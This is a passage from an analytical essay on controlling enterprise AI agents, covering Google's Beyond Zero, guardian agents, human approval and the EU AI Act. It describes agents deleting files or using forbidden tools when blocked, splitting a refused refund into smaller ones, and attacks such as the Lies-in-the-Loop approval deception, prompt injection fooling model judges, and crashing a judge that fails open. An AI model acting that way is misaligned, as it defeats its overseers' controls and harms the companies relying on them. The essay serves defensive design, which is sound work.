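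They argue that too many facts bear on whether an action makes sense, and that the facts change too often for anyone to write them all down as rules. Valente and Zalewski (2026), in *Beyond Zero*, give the example of an employee whose current assignment involves only customers A, B and C. Her role probably lets her open any customer's file, because next month she may be working for D and E. A rule that named three customers would soon be out of date, and a large company would need people rewriting such rules all day. Dan Karpati of the security company Check Point makes a similar point about agents in Computer Weekly's *How organisations can secure AI agents* (2025). If an agent may resolve tickets or screen job applications, he says, it is hard to decide where its limits lie, so it takes AI to tell whether the agent is still doing its job. (Check Point sells such AI.)

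Rules can also miss violations that are evident only in the conversation. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in a retail setting, includes a rule-based guard called Tool-Guard, which checks a call's arguments, the state of the database and earlier tool results. If a customer agrees to exchange one item and the agent exchanges two, all of these may look valid. The alternative guard, Policy-Guard, is a model that also reads the whole conversation and the written policy.

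A judge of this kind might also reduce false denials. Unlike a rule that can only allow or refuse, it could ask for more information in doubtful cases, which may let legitimate actions through. If that worked well enough, managers would have less reason to loosen the control.

### How Beyond Zero works

Google's Beyond Zero is the most developed proposal of this kind. It extends BeyondCorp, the model Google published in 2014, which checks a person's identity and device before granting access to an application. Beyond Zero instead checks each action on each resource, and it applies to employees as well as agents. Valente and Zalewski describe four components.

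The first, Autonomous Governance, uses AI to build a model of the company from its HR, project-management and other records. The model includes each person's or agent's role, seniority and team, and the human who controls each agent. It also includes how sensitive each piece of data is, and what people are working on, which the system infers from assignments, group membership and past use and sharing.

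Event intake collects records of what people and agents do. Servers supply access logs, employees' devices supply browser state and local file activity, and agents supply their prompts, plans and tool calls. The system keeps processed facts in a fast cache for immediate decisions and stores the larger history long term.

The reasoning engine decides whether an action is safe, given what the system knows about the user and the resource. Its fast path checks attributes of the person, data and operation against a policy, and can stop a support employee from opening a VIP customer's record. Its slow path uses a model to look for complex anomalies over a longer stretch of activity, such as someone opening 500 per cent more files than their peers. The engine allows, denies or challenges the action, and its verdict feeds into a risk assessment that can affect the person's later requests, even in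 other applications.

The challenge infrastructure carries out the interruptions. A company can write policies against this one service and add new kinds of challenge without rebuilding each application.

Valente and Zalewski call the static policies the "floor", the minimum security that always applies. They call the reasoning engine above these policies the "ceiling", which adds friction when an action looks unusual or risky. "Ceiling" has a different meaning in Silverlock's term "capability ceiling".

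### Reasoning ahead of time

Running a large model before every file access would keep people waiting, so Beyond Zero does as much inference as it can in advance. It stores the results as attributes, which the fast path can look up at the moment of access.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a system administrator logs in as usual but, in another window, looks up basic facts about the company's architecture that any experienced colleague would know. The system stores these signals and turns them into an attribute that marks a possible risk. When the administrator then attempts a rapid series of operations, the fast path detects both the risk attribute and a high-risk operation, stops the operation and requires a touch of the security key. An attacker who had stolen only the password would fail at that point.

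The judgement may be out of date, a weakness Saltzer and Schroeder also saw in stored checks. If an employee takes over a colleague's accounts this morning and the model of the company has not been updated, a legitimate request will look suspicious. The opposite error, letting an employee keep access to an old project, could last longer because the employee has little reason to complain.

### Challenges and containments

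A challenge gathers more information before the system decides whether to grant access. It might require a written justification, a touch of a security key, a manager's approval or a selfie that proves the person is at the machine. The system can check some answers against other evidence. If someone tries to email a document to a personal account, for example, the system can compare their justification with the document's contents.

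A containment revokes some or all of a person's or agent's access because the system has already detected a risk. It lasts longer than a challenge and is harder to undo. Passing a challenge lifts some containments, but the security team may interview the employee and their manager before lifting others. An unnecessary challenge takes a minute or an afternoon, depending on who has to approve, whereas a mistaken containment can stop someone from working.

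Some vendors sell a more drastic form of containment. CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is identifying the right agent to stop in time. Containment in Beyond Zero has the same difficulty, because it depends on the reasoning engine recognising a problem.

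### SalesGenie, from request to containment

The paper's main example is an internal agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports. An employee prompts it, and it tries to query a highly sensitive strategy document in Google Drive.

| Step | What happens | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | BeyondCorp finds that the agent and the employee both have valid certificates and permission to read sales reports, and allows access | Before the access |
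| Context | The reasoning engine finds that the employee works only on financial-services accounts in the US Northeast and has a raised risk score, and that usually only the strategy and finance teams open this kind of data | Before the access, largely from facts prepared earlier |
| Decision | A policy requires a matching work assignment for Highly Confidential data. The engine finds none and issues two challenges | Before the access |
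| Challenges | The employee must confirm that they intended the access, then obtain approval from the team that owns the data | Before the access, which waits for the answers |
| Slower inference | A model examines the employee's recent accesses and may find signs of an attempt to take data out | After the attempt, and after the earlier accesses it examines |
| Containment | The employee fails the challenges, and the system revokes access | After any earlier reads, but before further ones |

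The strategy document stays closed throughout, because the system issues its challenges before it grants access. The slower steps can prevent further losses, but they can't recover data that left during earlier accesses.

The decision in this example depends on an ordinary rule that Highly Confidential data requires a matching work assignment. If a reliable database recorded who is assigned to what and which documents are sensitive, the first view's gateway could apply the same rule. The AI mainly helps by working out these facts, which may be a large contribution, since few companies keep such records complete by hand. But the example gives little evidence that a model needs to make the decision at the moment of access. A task template limited to sales reports would also have blocked the strategy document, without using any information about the employee's accounts.

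The system contains the employee, although the agent made the request. The first challenge helps distinguish a rogue agent from a dishonest user, because an employee who never wanted the document can say so. Valente and Zalewski don't explain what then happens to SalesGenie, or how the system avoids containing an employee whose agent was hijacked. They expect the system to make the vast majority of containment decisions without human review.

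### What Google has reported so far

Valente and Zalewski do not report how often the system interrupts legitimate work, how often it allows a forbidden action, or how many containments turn out to be mistakes. The scale is also unclear. They say that agents require Google to authorise tens of millions of actions per second, but describe the new architecture as mediating thousands of decisions per second, and they do not explain the difference.

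Google presents the paper as the first of a series. In *Going Beyond Zero*, Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) announced in July that later papers would share implementation data. They also said that early internal prototypes and deployments were improving the detection of access abuse, but gave no numbers. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* found no published deadlines for the later papers. It also quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who calls the paper "aspirational" and points out that not all the components exist yet. Valente, who has since left Google, says the company had built something internally that was well ahead of anyone else for a long time. Both accounts can be true, but without error rates nobody outside Google can tell how well the working parts perform.

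### Guardian agents and safe alternatives

Some designs require much less information about the company than Beyond Zero, because they judge an agent's action mainly against the task it was given. People sometimes call the supervising software a guardian agent. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the guard is a model that receives the original instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If the guard blocks the action, it gives a brief reason, and the agent proposes another from the same state.

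The subscription renewal fits the "unrelated" label. A competent guard should block it if the instruction is to pay tonight's approved invoices, even though nobody wrote a rule about renewals. The same guard could reasonably allow it if the instruction is to keep invoice processing running, so the guard's judgement can be only as exact as the description of the task.

A "guardian agent" can be a set of rules rather than a model. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) are lightweight rules applied to the agent's plan and proposed call. They can pass a call, block it or return a correction, such as a note that a user ID is missing. The agent can retry up to a set limit, after which the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

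Check Point uses the term "agentic steering" for a system that compares each planned action with the original task, blocks dangerous actions and tries to offer a safe alternative. According to the Finnish electronics publication ETN, the company believes the system should immediately stop an agent that an outside attacker has hijacked. But Check Point considers it much more common for an agent to pursue its task too single-mindedly and delete files or use a forbidden tool when it meets an obstacle. Shutting that agent down also ends the useful work, perhaps halfway through a software migration.

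In Check Point's own experiments, offering agents a safe alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did with no protection. These are a vendor's results from a research environment, not a test of a product. ETN's account doesn't name the models or attacks or give a sample size or success rates, so readers can't judge from it how close the two methods were in preventing attacks.

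Other experiments make the result plausible. *RAIL Guard* (2026) recorded 31 cases in which an agent revised its plan after safety feedback, and the agent never switched to a different unsafe call. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), agents completed the authorised action after 12 of the 13 times the guard blocked an unauthorised one. But in all nine cases where the guard wrongly blocked an authorised action, the agent failed to complete it. These samples are small, but they suggest that a chance to try again helps mainly when the block was correct, since an agent that was already doing the right thing has no better alternative to find.

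Steering an agent doesn't require a model to judge its actions, either. Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, track how data moves through an agent's work, check it against written policies and return specific feedback after a violation. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attacks succeeded and agents completed more tasks than they did without a defence. *LEANGUARD* (2026) also uses formal rules and tells the agent which obligation a refused call failed to meet. Agents corrected their calls more often with this feedback than after a bare refusal. Airlock Digital sells a product that returns an administrator's explanation or suggested alternative under a fixed policy, according to Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026). So even if Check Point's result holds up, it supports helpful refusals but doesn't show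 that a model has to decide what to refuse.

Designers disagree about how much to tell the agent after a refusal. *StepGuard* (2026) prompts the agent to reflect but hides the guard's reasoning, while Policy-Guard explains the violation and suggests a compliant next step. An explanation helps an uncompromised agent, but it might also help a hijacked one get around the guard. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent reads the feedback and either refuses the request or proposes a new call, which the guardrail checks again. That second check isn't guaranteed. *Influence Is Not Authority* found that in one guard, AttriGuard, an intervention could change whether the next privileged call received the usual audit.

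### Text that misleads both the agent and the judge

A judge that reads the agent's context also reads anything an attacker has planted there. NIST explains that agents based on language models generally combine trusted instructions and outside data into one input, and that attackers exploit this lack of separation. A judge built on the same kind of model has the same weakness if it reads the same material. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* asks why someone who can trick one model couldn't also trick the model that checks it, and lists ways around guardrails, such as invisible characters and requests phrased as poems.

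Lakera, a Check Point subsidiary, has published on both sides of this issue. The blog page that carries its *READY OR NOT* (2026) lists one article about controlling what agents "should do in context" and another on why model judges fail as a defence against prompt injection.

A judge is still useful despite this objection, because an attacker has to get past both models. Suppose a planted message misleads the agent 5 per cent of the time and the judge 5 per cent of the time. If the failures were independent, both models would be misled in 0.25 per cent of attempts. But if the messages that mislead the agent also mislead the judge half the time, the figure is 2.5 per cent, ten times as high. Companies therefore need to know how often the judge fails on attacks that already work against the agent, which can't be worked out from its average performance on all attacks. Performance also varies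 with the type of attack. In *CAITLYN* (2026), at most 0.4 per cent of attacks got past a model judge on a sample from AgentDojo, compared with roughly 16 to 24 per cent on the SafeClawBench benchmark.

A better defence is to give the judge evidence that the attacker can't write. In the SalesGenie example, the verdict depends on the employee's assignment and the document's classification, and an instruction hidden in an email to the agent would change neither. This gives Beyond Zero an advantage over a guard that only rereads the agent's conversation.

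But this protection is incomplete. Beyond Zero also uses the agent's prompts and plans to infer whether an action matches the user's intention. Its AI assesses documents in advance, so text planted in a document might influence that document's classification. It also infers what people work on partly from past use, which a patient intruder could try to shape. Valente and Zalewski mention prompt injection as a danger to agents but don't discuss attacks on the reasoning engine.

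### Checking a judgement

A company can prove that a Cedar rule never permits a payment above $5,000, but it has no comparable way to prove that a model will recognise every payment that makes no business sense. A Hacker News commenter quoted by InfoQ wrote that "non-deterministic access controls are a terrible idea". Valente and Zalewski partly agree, and they keep static policies because a fully dynamic model would be hard to verify.

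Anthropic's internal monitoring for sabotage by its Claude models shows the difficulty. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that the monitoring faced 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. It missed 20 of them in every trial and caught only eight every time. It caught the other 12 in only some trials, so a single successful test would have been weak evidence that the next run would succeed.

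Judges can also be poor at reasoning about context, which is supposed to be the reason for using them. StepGuard's error analysis found that its guard could give too much weight to a sensitive tool or suspicious surroundings, and too little to whether the user had authorised the action. A guard with that fault would tend to block an unusual but approved bank transfer. The analysis also found that the guard missed some dangers that emerged only over several steps.

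One response is to let the model supply a finding and leave the decision to a rule, as Amazon's AgentCore does with its content filters. Check Point's detectors can now also supply findings to AgentCore's policies, according to IT-Online's *Check Point announces integration with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). Beyond Zero's fast path has a similar structure. An auditor can then see which rule applied and which findings it used, but can't prove the findings were correct.

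A company also has to decide what happens when the judge returns no verdict. Policy-Guard, as tested in TACT-Bench, lets the call through if an error prevents verification. This keeps the agent working, but anyone who can make the judge crash can then remove the check on a payment or deletion.

### What the system has to know about staff

Beyond Zero needs a detailed record of a person's work to judge whether an action is normal for them. This record draws on job and seniority records, reporting lines, past file use, browser state and activity on the employee's device. In the administrator scenario, the system treats looking up basic questions in another window as a sign of risk. But a real administrator who is new, unwell or covering for a colleague might look up the same things.

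Valente and Zalewski don't discuss employee privacy. They don't say how long the system keeps its long-term record, who may read it, or whether employees can see and correct their risk scores. Being able to correct a score matters for accuracy as well as fairness, because an employee often knows best that an assignment has changed. Staff who know that looking up a basic question may count against them might stop asking, which would make them worse at their jobs.

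Much of this burden comes from judging people as well as agents. OSGuard's guard needs only the instruction, the interface and the proposed action, not anyone's seniority or file history. A company that only wants to judge its agents can start with those three inputs. It would not notice that the employee behind SalesGenie had been looking at unrelated material all week, and it would have to decide whether noticing this would justify the surveillance.

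### Whether the judge can widen access

Defenders of the second view reply to many of these objections that the judge only adds restrictions. If $F$ is the set of actions that the static policies allow and $J$ is the set that the judge allows, an action that must pass both belongs to

$$F \cap J \subseteq F$$

A misled judge could then fail to stop an action that the static policies allow, but it could never permit one that they forbid. It could still wrongly deny legitimate actions.

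The Beyond Zero paper partly supports this reply. Valente and Zalewski describe static policies that always apply and dynamic controls that add stronger security on top. In the SalesGenie example, the older check allows the access and the newer one adds challenges. But they also say that a person's or agent's "access bubble" can grow or shrink with the needs of the moment. In a mature system, they expect the engine to waive security-key checks when the risk seems low, and passing a challenge can weaken a containment. All of this could happen within fixed outer limits, but they don't specify those limits or say that the bubble can never exceed them.

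The static policies may also depend on a model's output. Beyond Zero's AI turns HR records and documents into attributes that both static and dynamic policies can use. If $a$ stands for those attributes, the static limit is $F(a)$, and a mistaken attribute can enlarge it without any change to the rules. For example, if the AI wrongly links the salesperson in the SalesGenie example to a strategic-planning project, the request passes the rule about Highly Confidential data because the salesperson appears to have a matching assignment. A company that wants the reply to hold strictly would have to base its outer limits on facts that no model can alter, such as a list of projects that a manager has approved.

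Even then, the protection depends on how narrow those limits are. A company that trusts its judge may see less need to narrow broad permissions, and each violation the judge misses could then do more damage. If the outer limit is an approved batch of invoices, the invoice agent can't pay for the renewal even if the judge is misled.

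## The third view: human approval for a few actions, familiar controls for the rest

Supporters of the third view doubt that every action needs a new kind of check. They would require human approval for the few actions that are costly, regulated or hard to reverse. For everything else, they would rely on least privilege, logs, separated duties, isolated environments and the ability to undo mistakes. They think the limit that stops the invoice agent from renewing the subscription is typical in being older than agents, since finance departments have long approved payments in batches.

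Practitioners often argue this from experience. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Andrew Tannenbaum, who co-heads cybersecurity at the law firm A&O Shearman, recommends starting with "the same types of best practices and controls" that protect company systems generally. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says a company can isolate an agent with familiar tools such as network segmentation and firewall rules. "We've been doing this for decades," she says. She is speaking only about isolation, and she also sees value in guardian agents, so she isn't arguing that the old methods are enough.

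Like Silverlock's view, this one narrows the agent's access, but it needs less new infrastructure. The company gives the agent its own account with few rights and uses the limits already available in the company's payment system, code repository and firewall. It doesn't have to issue a credential for each task or build a gateway that checks every call. Staff know how to run these controls, and auditors know how to examine them.

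### Familiar controls around a coding agent

OpenAI shows how several of these controls combine. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private repository, but the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. Dependency and repository rules block both changes. The agent's account has permission to propose a fix but not to merge it into the main code, and network limits restrict where the agent can send data. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but a person must accept the change before it reaches production. This is separation of duties in the original sense because a human holds one of the roles, which avoids the weakness of giving both to copies of one model.

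Isolation can be just as simple. Aaron Beardslee of the security company Securonix told IT Brew that he lets his agents communicate only on "very specific ports to a very specific target". Isolation can also reduce the number of approvals. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs operations inside the isolated environment automatically and interrupts the user only for those that cross the boundary.

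If people can easily undo an action, a company may not need to check it in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which the coding agent Claude Code edits files inside the user's project without a check, because the user can review the edits through version control. This reasoning doesn't apply to a payment or an email. Even stopping an agent takes more than one step. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that revoking the token does not stop work already under way.

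Logs and named owners help people find and repair what the other controls missed. Ben Beath of Avanade, a Microsoft services company, has a rule that no agent goes live without a named person to contact if it breaks. He told IT Brew that people often have no real answer when asked who that person is.

### What six national cyber agencies recommend

Governments have given this view some support. On 1 May 2026, the US agency CISA (2026) announced guidance written with the US National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), advises companies to manage AI security within their established frameworks, on the grounds that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems.

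The agencies say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. They would require it where errors could have serious consequences, such as system resets, sending data out of the network, and deleting critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs, the request should stay in quarantine until a person reviews it. The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a human also approve high-stakes ones.

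The rest of the list is largely familiar: minimum privileges, credentials that expire when the job ends, separate environments for high-risk agents, no write access to logs, and a way to roll a system back to a known good state. The agencies also suggest separate roles for the agents that plan, read and act. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on minimum permissions and on human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions.

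But the agencies only partly support the third view, because they also want a central decision point to verify identity and authorisation for each request, which is close to what Silverlock and AWS propose. In one of their scenarios, a support agent keeps relying on permissions that the system checked only at start-up. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can then call sensitive account-management functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Familiar controls fail in this case because the company checked access only once.

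The guidance contains no measurements, and some of it would be hard to follow literally. An agent that uses web services sends data out of the network all day, and a person who had to approve every transfer would soon stop reading the requests. The agencies also say that companies should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, that would rule out an agent that pays suppliers, even if a person approved each payment.

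### Choosing the approvals in a customer-support workflow

OpenAI offers three measures for deciding where a stronger control belongs:

- The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The effective blast radius is the harm that is still possible after the company has enforced its controls.
- The maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision.

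Suppose a support agent reads cases, looks up accounts, replies to customers, issues refunds and updates contact details. If it uses a typical employee's account, its reachable surface might include every customer record, any email address and refunds of any size. Its maximum completed effect could then be as large as sending the whole customer database to a stranger without anyone else making a decision.

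The company can shrink most of this without asking anyone to approve anything. The limits in the table are invented, but they show how the measures work:

| Step | Familiar control | Worst effect the agent can complete alone | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the case and account | Access only to the customer on the open case, with sensitive fields hidden | One customer's ordinary details enter the agent's context | None |
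| Draft a reply | Drafts stay in the support system | A bad draft | None |
| Send the reply | Only to the address on file, without internal attachments | A wrong or embarrassing message to the right customer | For legal complaints and compensation claims |
| Issue a refund | $50 per case and $500 a day | $500 a day in mistaken refunds | Above either limit |
| Change the contact address | None that helps | Later replies, with the customer's details, go to a stranger | Always |
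| Delete an account | The agent has no such tool | None | A person does it in another system |

Changing an address needs approval, even though it looks like the most harmless write on the list and is easy to reverse. Everything sent afterwards goes to the new address, which defeats the control on replies. Similarly, refunds need a daily limit because, if the agent handles 200 cases a day, a limit of $50 per case would still let a misled agent give away $10,000 in one day before anyone made a decision.

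Approving a reply can't undo the reading in the first row, and OpenAI notes that the harness may already have sent retrieved data to the model's provider. Only narrower access can reduce that exposure.

If each of the 200 daily cases takes eight tool calls, approving every call would mean 1,600 requests a day. If one case in twenty reaches an approval in the table, a person sees ten cases a day. The row about replies is the weakest because it depends on recognising that a message concerns a compensation claim. If the agent sets the case's category, it can avoid the approval by choosing the wrong one. Having the customer choose the category on a form would be safer, though customers make mistakes too. Routine replies that skip approval can still contain a promise the company never meant to make.

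### What the approver sees and what then runs

An approver learns very little from a request that names a familiar service and offers an "Approve" button. OpenAI would show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin give the example of a request to publish a make-up quiz. The request names the course, quiz, student, and opening and closing times. It also includes a fingerprint of the questions, so that any later change would show, and two preconditions: the quiz has had no attempts and is not yet published.

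Complete details don't help the user if they are false. In many coding agents, the agent writes the summary that the user approves. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which a compromised agent shows a harmless description and runs something else. In the paper's example, the approval request reads "Apply the recommended editor settings", but the command contains encoded text that downloads and runs a program from an attacker's server.

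Digital signatures and banking devices raised the same problem earlier, and designers solved it by having a trusted component display exactly what the user is about to sign. Weng adapts this idea to agents and sets four conditions for a sound approval:

- A trusted component outside the agent produces the description from the real action, and treats the agent's own account as untrusted text.
- The description includes the facts that matter to security, such as where data will go, whether the action reads passwords, and whether it destroys anything irreversibly.
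- The request and the answer travel over a channel that the agent can't draw on, cover up or answer by itself.
- The approval covers only the action shown, and no other action can execute under it.

Weng's prototype implements the command analysis, the description and the link between approval and execution. To make that link, it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the approved action and blocks any action whose hash differs. It blocked all three substitutions that Weng tried. The prototype assumes, but doesn't enforce, that every action passes through the trusted component and that the agent can't interfere with the approval channel.

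The hard part was describing the action. Weng tested the prototype on GTFOBins, a public catalogue he had no part in writing, which lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs. The prototype flagged 90 per cent of 1,330 commands and silently passed the rest. For about two-thirds of the flagged commands, it could only warn that it could not inspect them. It also marked as uninspectable 87 per cent of 28,798 examples of normal usage from another public catalogue, so a user would see warnings almost constantly. Trusting more programs would reduce the warnings, but every command it silently passed in the first test went through a program it already trusted.

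These results are discouraging for agents that run arbitrary commands, but probably less so for the support agent. A refund request has a customer, an amount and a case number, which software can display without decoding anything. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* shows that Weng's fourth condition is incomplete for business systems. An approved call can stay identical, so that its hash still matches, while its effect changes. For example, an address may stand for a group that has gained members since the approval. The paper's remedy, EffectGuard, is a wrapper that does a trial run of risky actions so that the human approves their effects. Preconditions like those in the quiz example also help, if the system checks them again just before it acts.

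Many companies handle approvals in a separate system from the one that runs the workflow. The workflow software then can't ensure that every path to the action includes an approval, and its log may record the approver's decision without the evidence the approver saw. *Guarded Commits* (2026) puts the decision inside the workflow and enforces it at the point where the action takes effect. Its experiments show that this is feasible, but don't compare it with an approval system already in use.

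### Approving a plan or approving an action

A person can approve an agent's plan before it starts work, instead of approving each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* covers ACE, a research design that replaces step-by-step prompts with a single decision about an abstract plan. Devin, a commercial coding agent, asks for approval of the plan and later of the finished code change.

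Users seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3 per cent of requests to perform a single action. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that plan approval catches more dangerous actions, since people also reject a plan when they would rather do the job another way.

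A plan comes before the agent has learned much. "Match tonight's invoices, pay those that match and report the rest" doesn't include renewing a subscription, because the agent discovers the expiring contract only after it starts work. Approving that plan won't stop the agent from paying for the renewal unless software enforces the plan as the limit of the task. A plan also lacks details that don't exist yet, such as the account number on a changed invoice. Plan approval is therefore better for setting the limits of a task, and action approval is better for the few steps whose exact values matter.

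### How closely people read approval requests

Human approval gives no protection if people approve requests without reading them. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97 per cent. A high acceptance rate does not by itself show that users aren't reading the prompts, because if one request in 500 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8 per cent of all requests.

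Anthropic's controlled study is more informative. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

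Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual prompts with its own automated classifier as the default, so it had an interest in people scoring poorly. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, and people may be more careful with a company's production database. Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If the timing wasn't random, the decline may partly reflect the kind of person who gets through 50 prompts in a session. But even if more careful users caught three times the testers' 13.6 per cent, they would still miss more than half.

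Users also switch the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. This is the best evidence so far that people remove a control that interrupts them too often, although it comes from software developers choosing their own settings rather than companies setting policy.

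*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompt told them too little. One such prompt was for the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. These reports can't show how often approval works, because people don't file reports when it does.

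Code reviewers have more time than someone clicking through prompts, but they may also become less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agents' proposed code changes by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth of the reviewers' experience. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same repositories, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

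Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits this pattern best, but they can't rule out that comments fell because the agents' code improved and gave reviewers less to comment on. Their results are a reason to measure how reviewers change over time, but they don't prove that the reviewers stopped looking.

Research on browser warnings is more encouraging. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) used telemetry on more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, but 70.2 per cent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. People evidently don't ignore every warning, and their response depends heavily on the kind of warning and its design.

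### Keeping approvals rare

Supporters of human approval reply that such studies mostly show what happens when software asks too often. They would require approval for only a few actions, rather than have a finance director approve every database query. An approver who gets ten requests a day, each showing the action's effect and destination, has time to think and a reason to expect that the request matters.

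The decline in Anthropic's study partly supports this reply. Even early in a session, before much fatigue could build up, testers let through about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so fewer prompts would have helped, but not enough. The content of the request and the approver's responsibility for the result probably matter too, and the study varied neither.

People can also approve the wrong thing after reading it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, as the subscription renewal does. Participants who approved each action individually let through about 40 per cent of those seven. Eighteen prompts are hardly enough to exhaust anyone, so participants may have approved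 many of the extra actions because they looked useful.

Participants in another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance, each choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but the share of unrequested actions that went through rose to about 60 per cent. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for. In a company, specialists would write the rules, and they might be more willing to choose "never". Yan's results also suggest that the approver should be someone who answers for the money or the data, rather than the user who wants the task finished.

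Keeping approvals rare also depends on sorting actions correctly. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common procedure in which software first blocks actions covered by a deny rule, then allows those covered by a low-risk rule, and sends the rest to a person. The rules depend on whether an action can be undone and how much damage it could do. Every action is sorted this way before it takes effect, so the third view does include an in-line control. Its rules can be much simpler than a detailed policy's because a person handles the difficult cases.

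This simple approach can fail with the subscription renewal. If only payments above $5,000 need a person's approval, no one would be asked to approve the $2,400 renewal. The company could use a familiar control and keep contracts in a separate system that the agent's account can't use, but someone has to think of that beforehand.

Agents also look for alternative paths after a person denies a request, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out. If a manager refuses a $300 refund, the support agent may try six refunds of $50, so the limit has to apply to the whole case to prevent this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the wider problem, in which a person approves actions that are each acceptable but together complete something the user forbade.

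### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law also relies on human oversight, but it rarely requires approval of individual actions. The oversight requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring. It would usually cover an agent that screens job applicants, but not one that pays invoices.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the provider either builds them in or specifies them for the organisation that uses the system. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it. For certain remote biometric identification systems, two people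 must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Many articles still say the duties begin in August 2026.

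Article 14 also requires that the people who oversee a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An approval button alone is therefore weak evidence of compliance. A company whose reviewers accept 1,600 requests a day would struggle to argue that they oversee the system effectively, even if its log contains a human approval for every action.

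## Must the check come before the effect?

Claude Code edits project files without a prior check because the user can reverse the edits later. If every agent mistake were as easy to repair, a company could let agents act, watch the logs and correct the mistakes. This would eliminate refusals of legitimate actions, which lead people to weaken in-line controls. How far a company can rely on this approach depends on the kind of action and on how long a mistake goes unnoticed.

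### What a company can undo

A versioned edit is the easiest to repair because the version-control system keeps every earlier state, and one command restores the old file. An edit usually does no harm before it is released. Once it goes live, the company can still restore the file but can't recover any sales it lost in the meantime.

Deleted data can be recovered only if a recent backup exists and the agent's credential couldn't delete that too. With nightly backups, a deletion late in the afternoon can destroy most of a day's work. Restoring also takes time, and a backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work.

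Once money has left the company, recovering it depends on who received it. An honest supplier will probably return a duplicate payment, but a fraudster won't. The company may be able to cancel the document-signing renewal, depending on the vendor's terms.

Disclosure is harder to undo, since a recipient who promises to delete a file may already have copied it. OpenAI points out that reading sensitive data may not change any system, but a company can't always undo a disclosure. Read-only access is therefore not automatically safe.

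An action can also become harder to undo as time passes. A change to a supplier's bank details is an ordinary edit on Wednesday, but it becomes a lost payment when Friday's payment run uses the new account number. Speed matters too. If an agent makes $r$ mistakes a minute, and people take $d$ minutes to notice and $s$ more to stop it, the number of actions to repair is

$$n = r\,(d + s)$$

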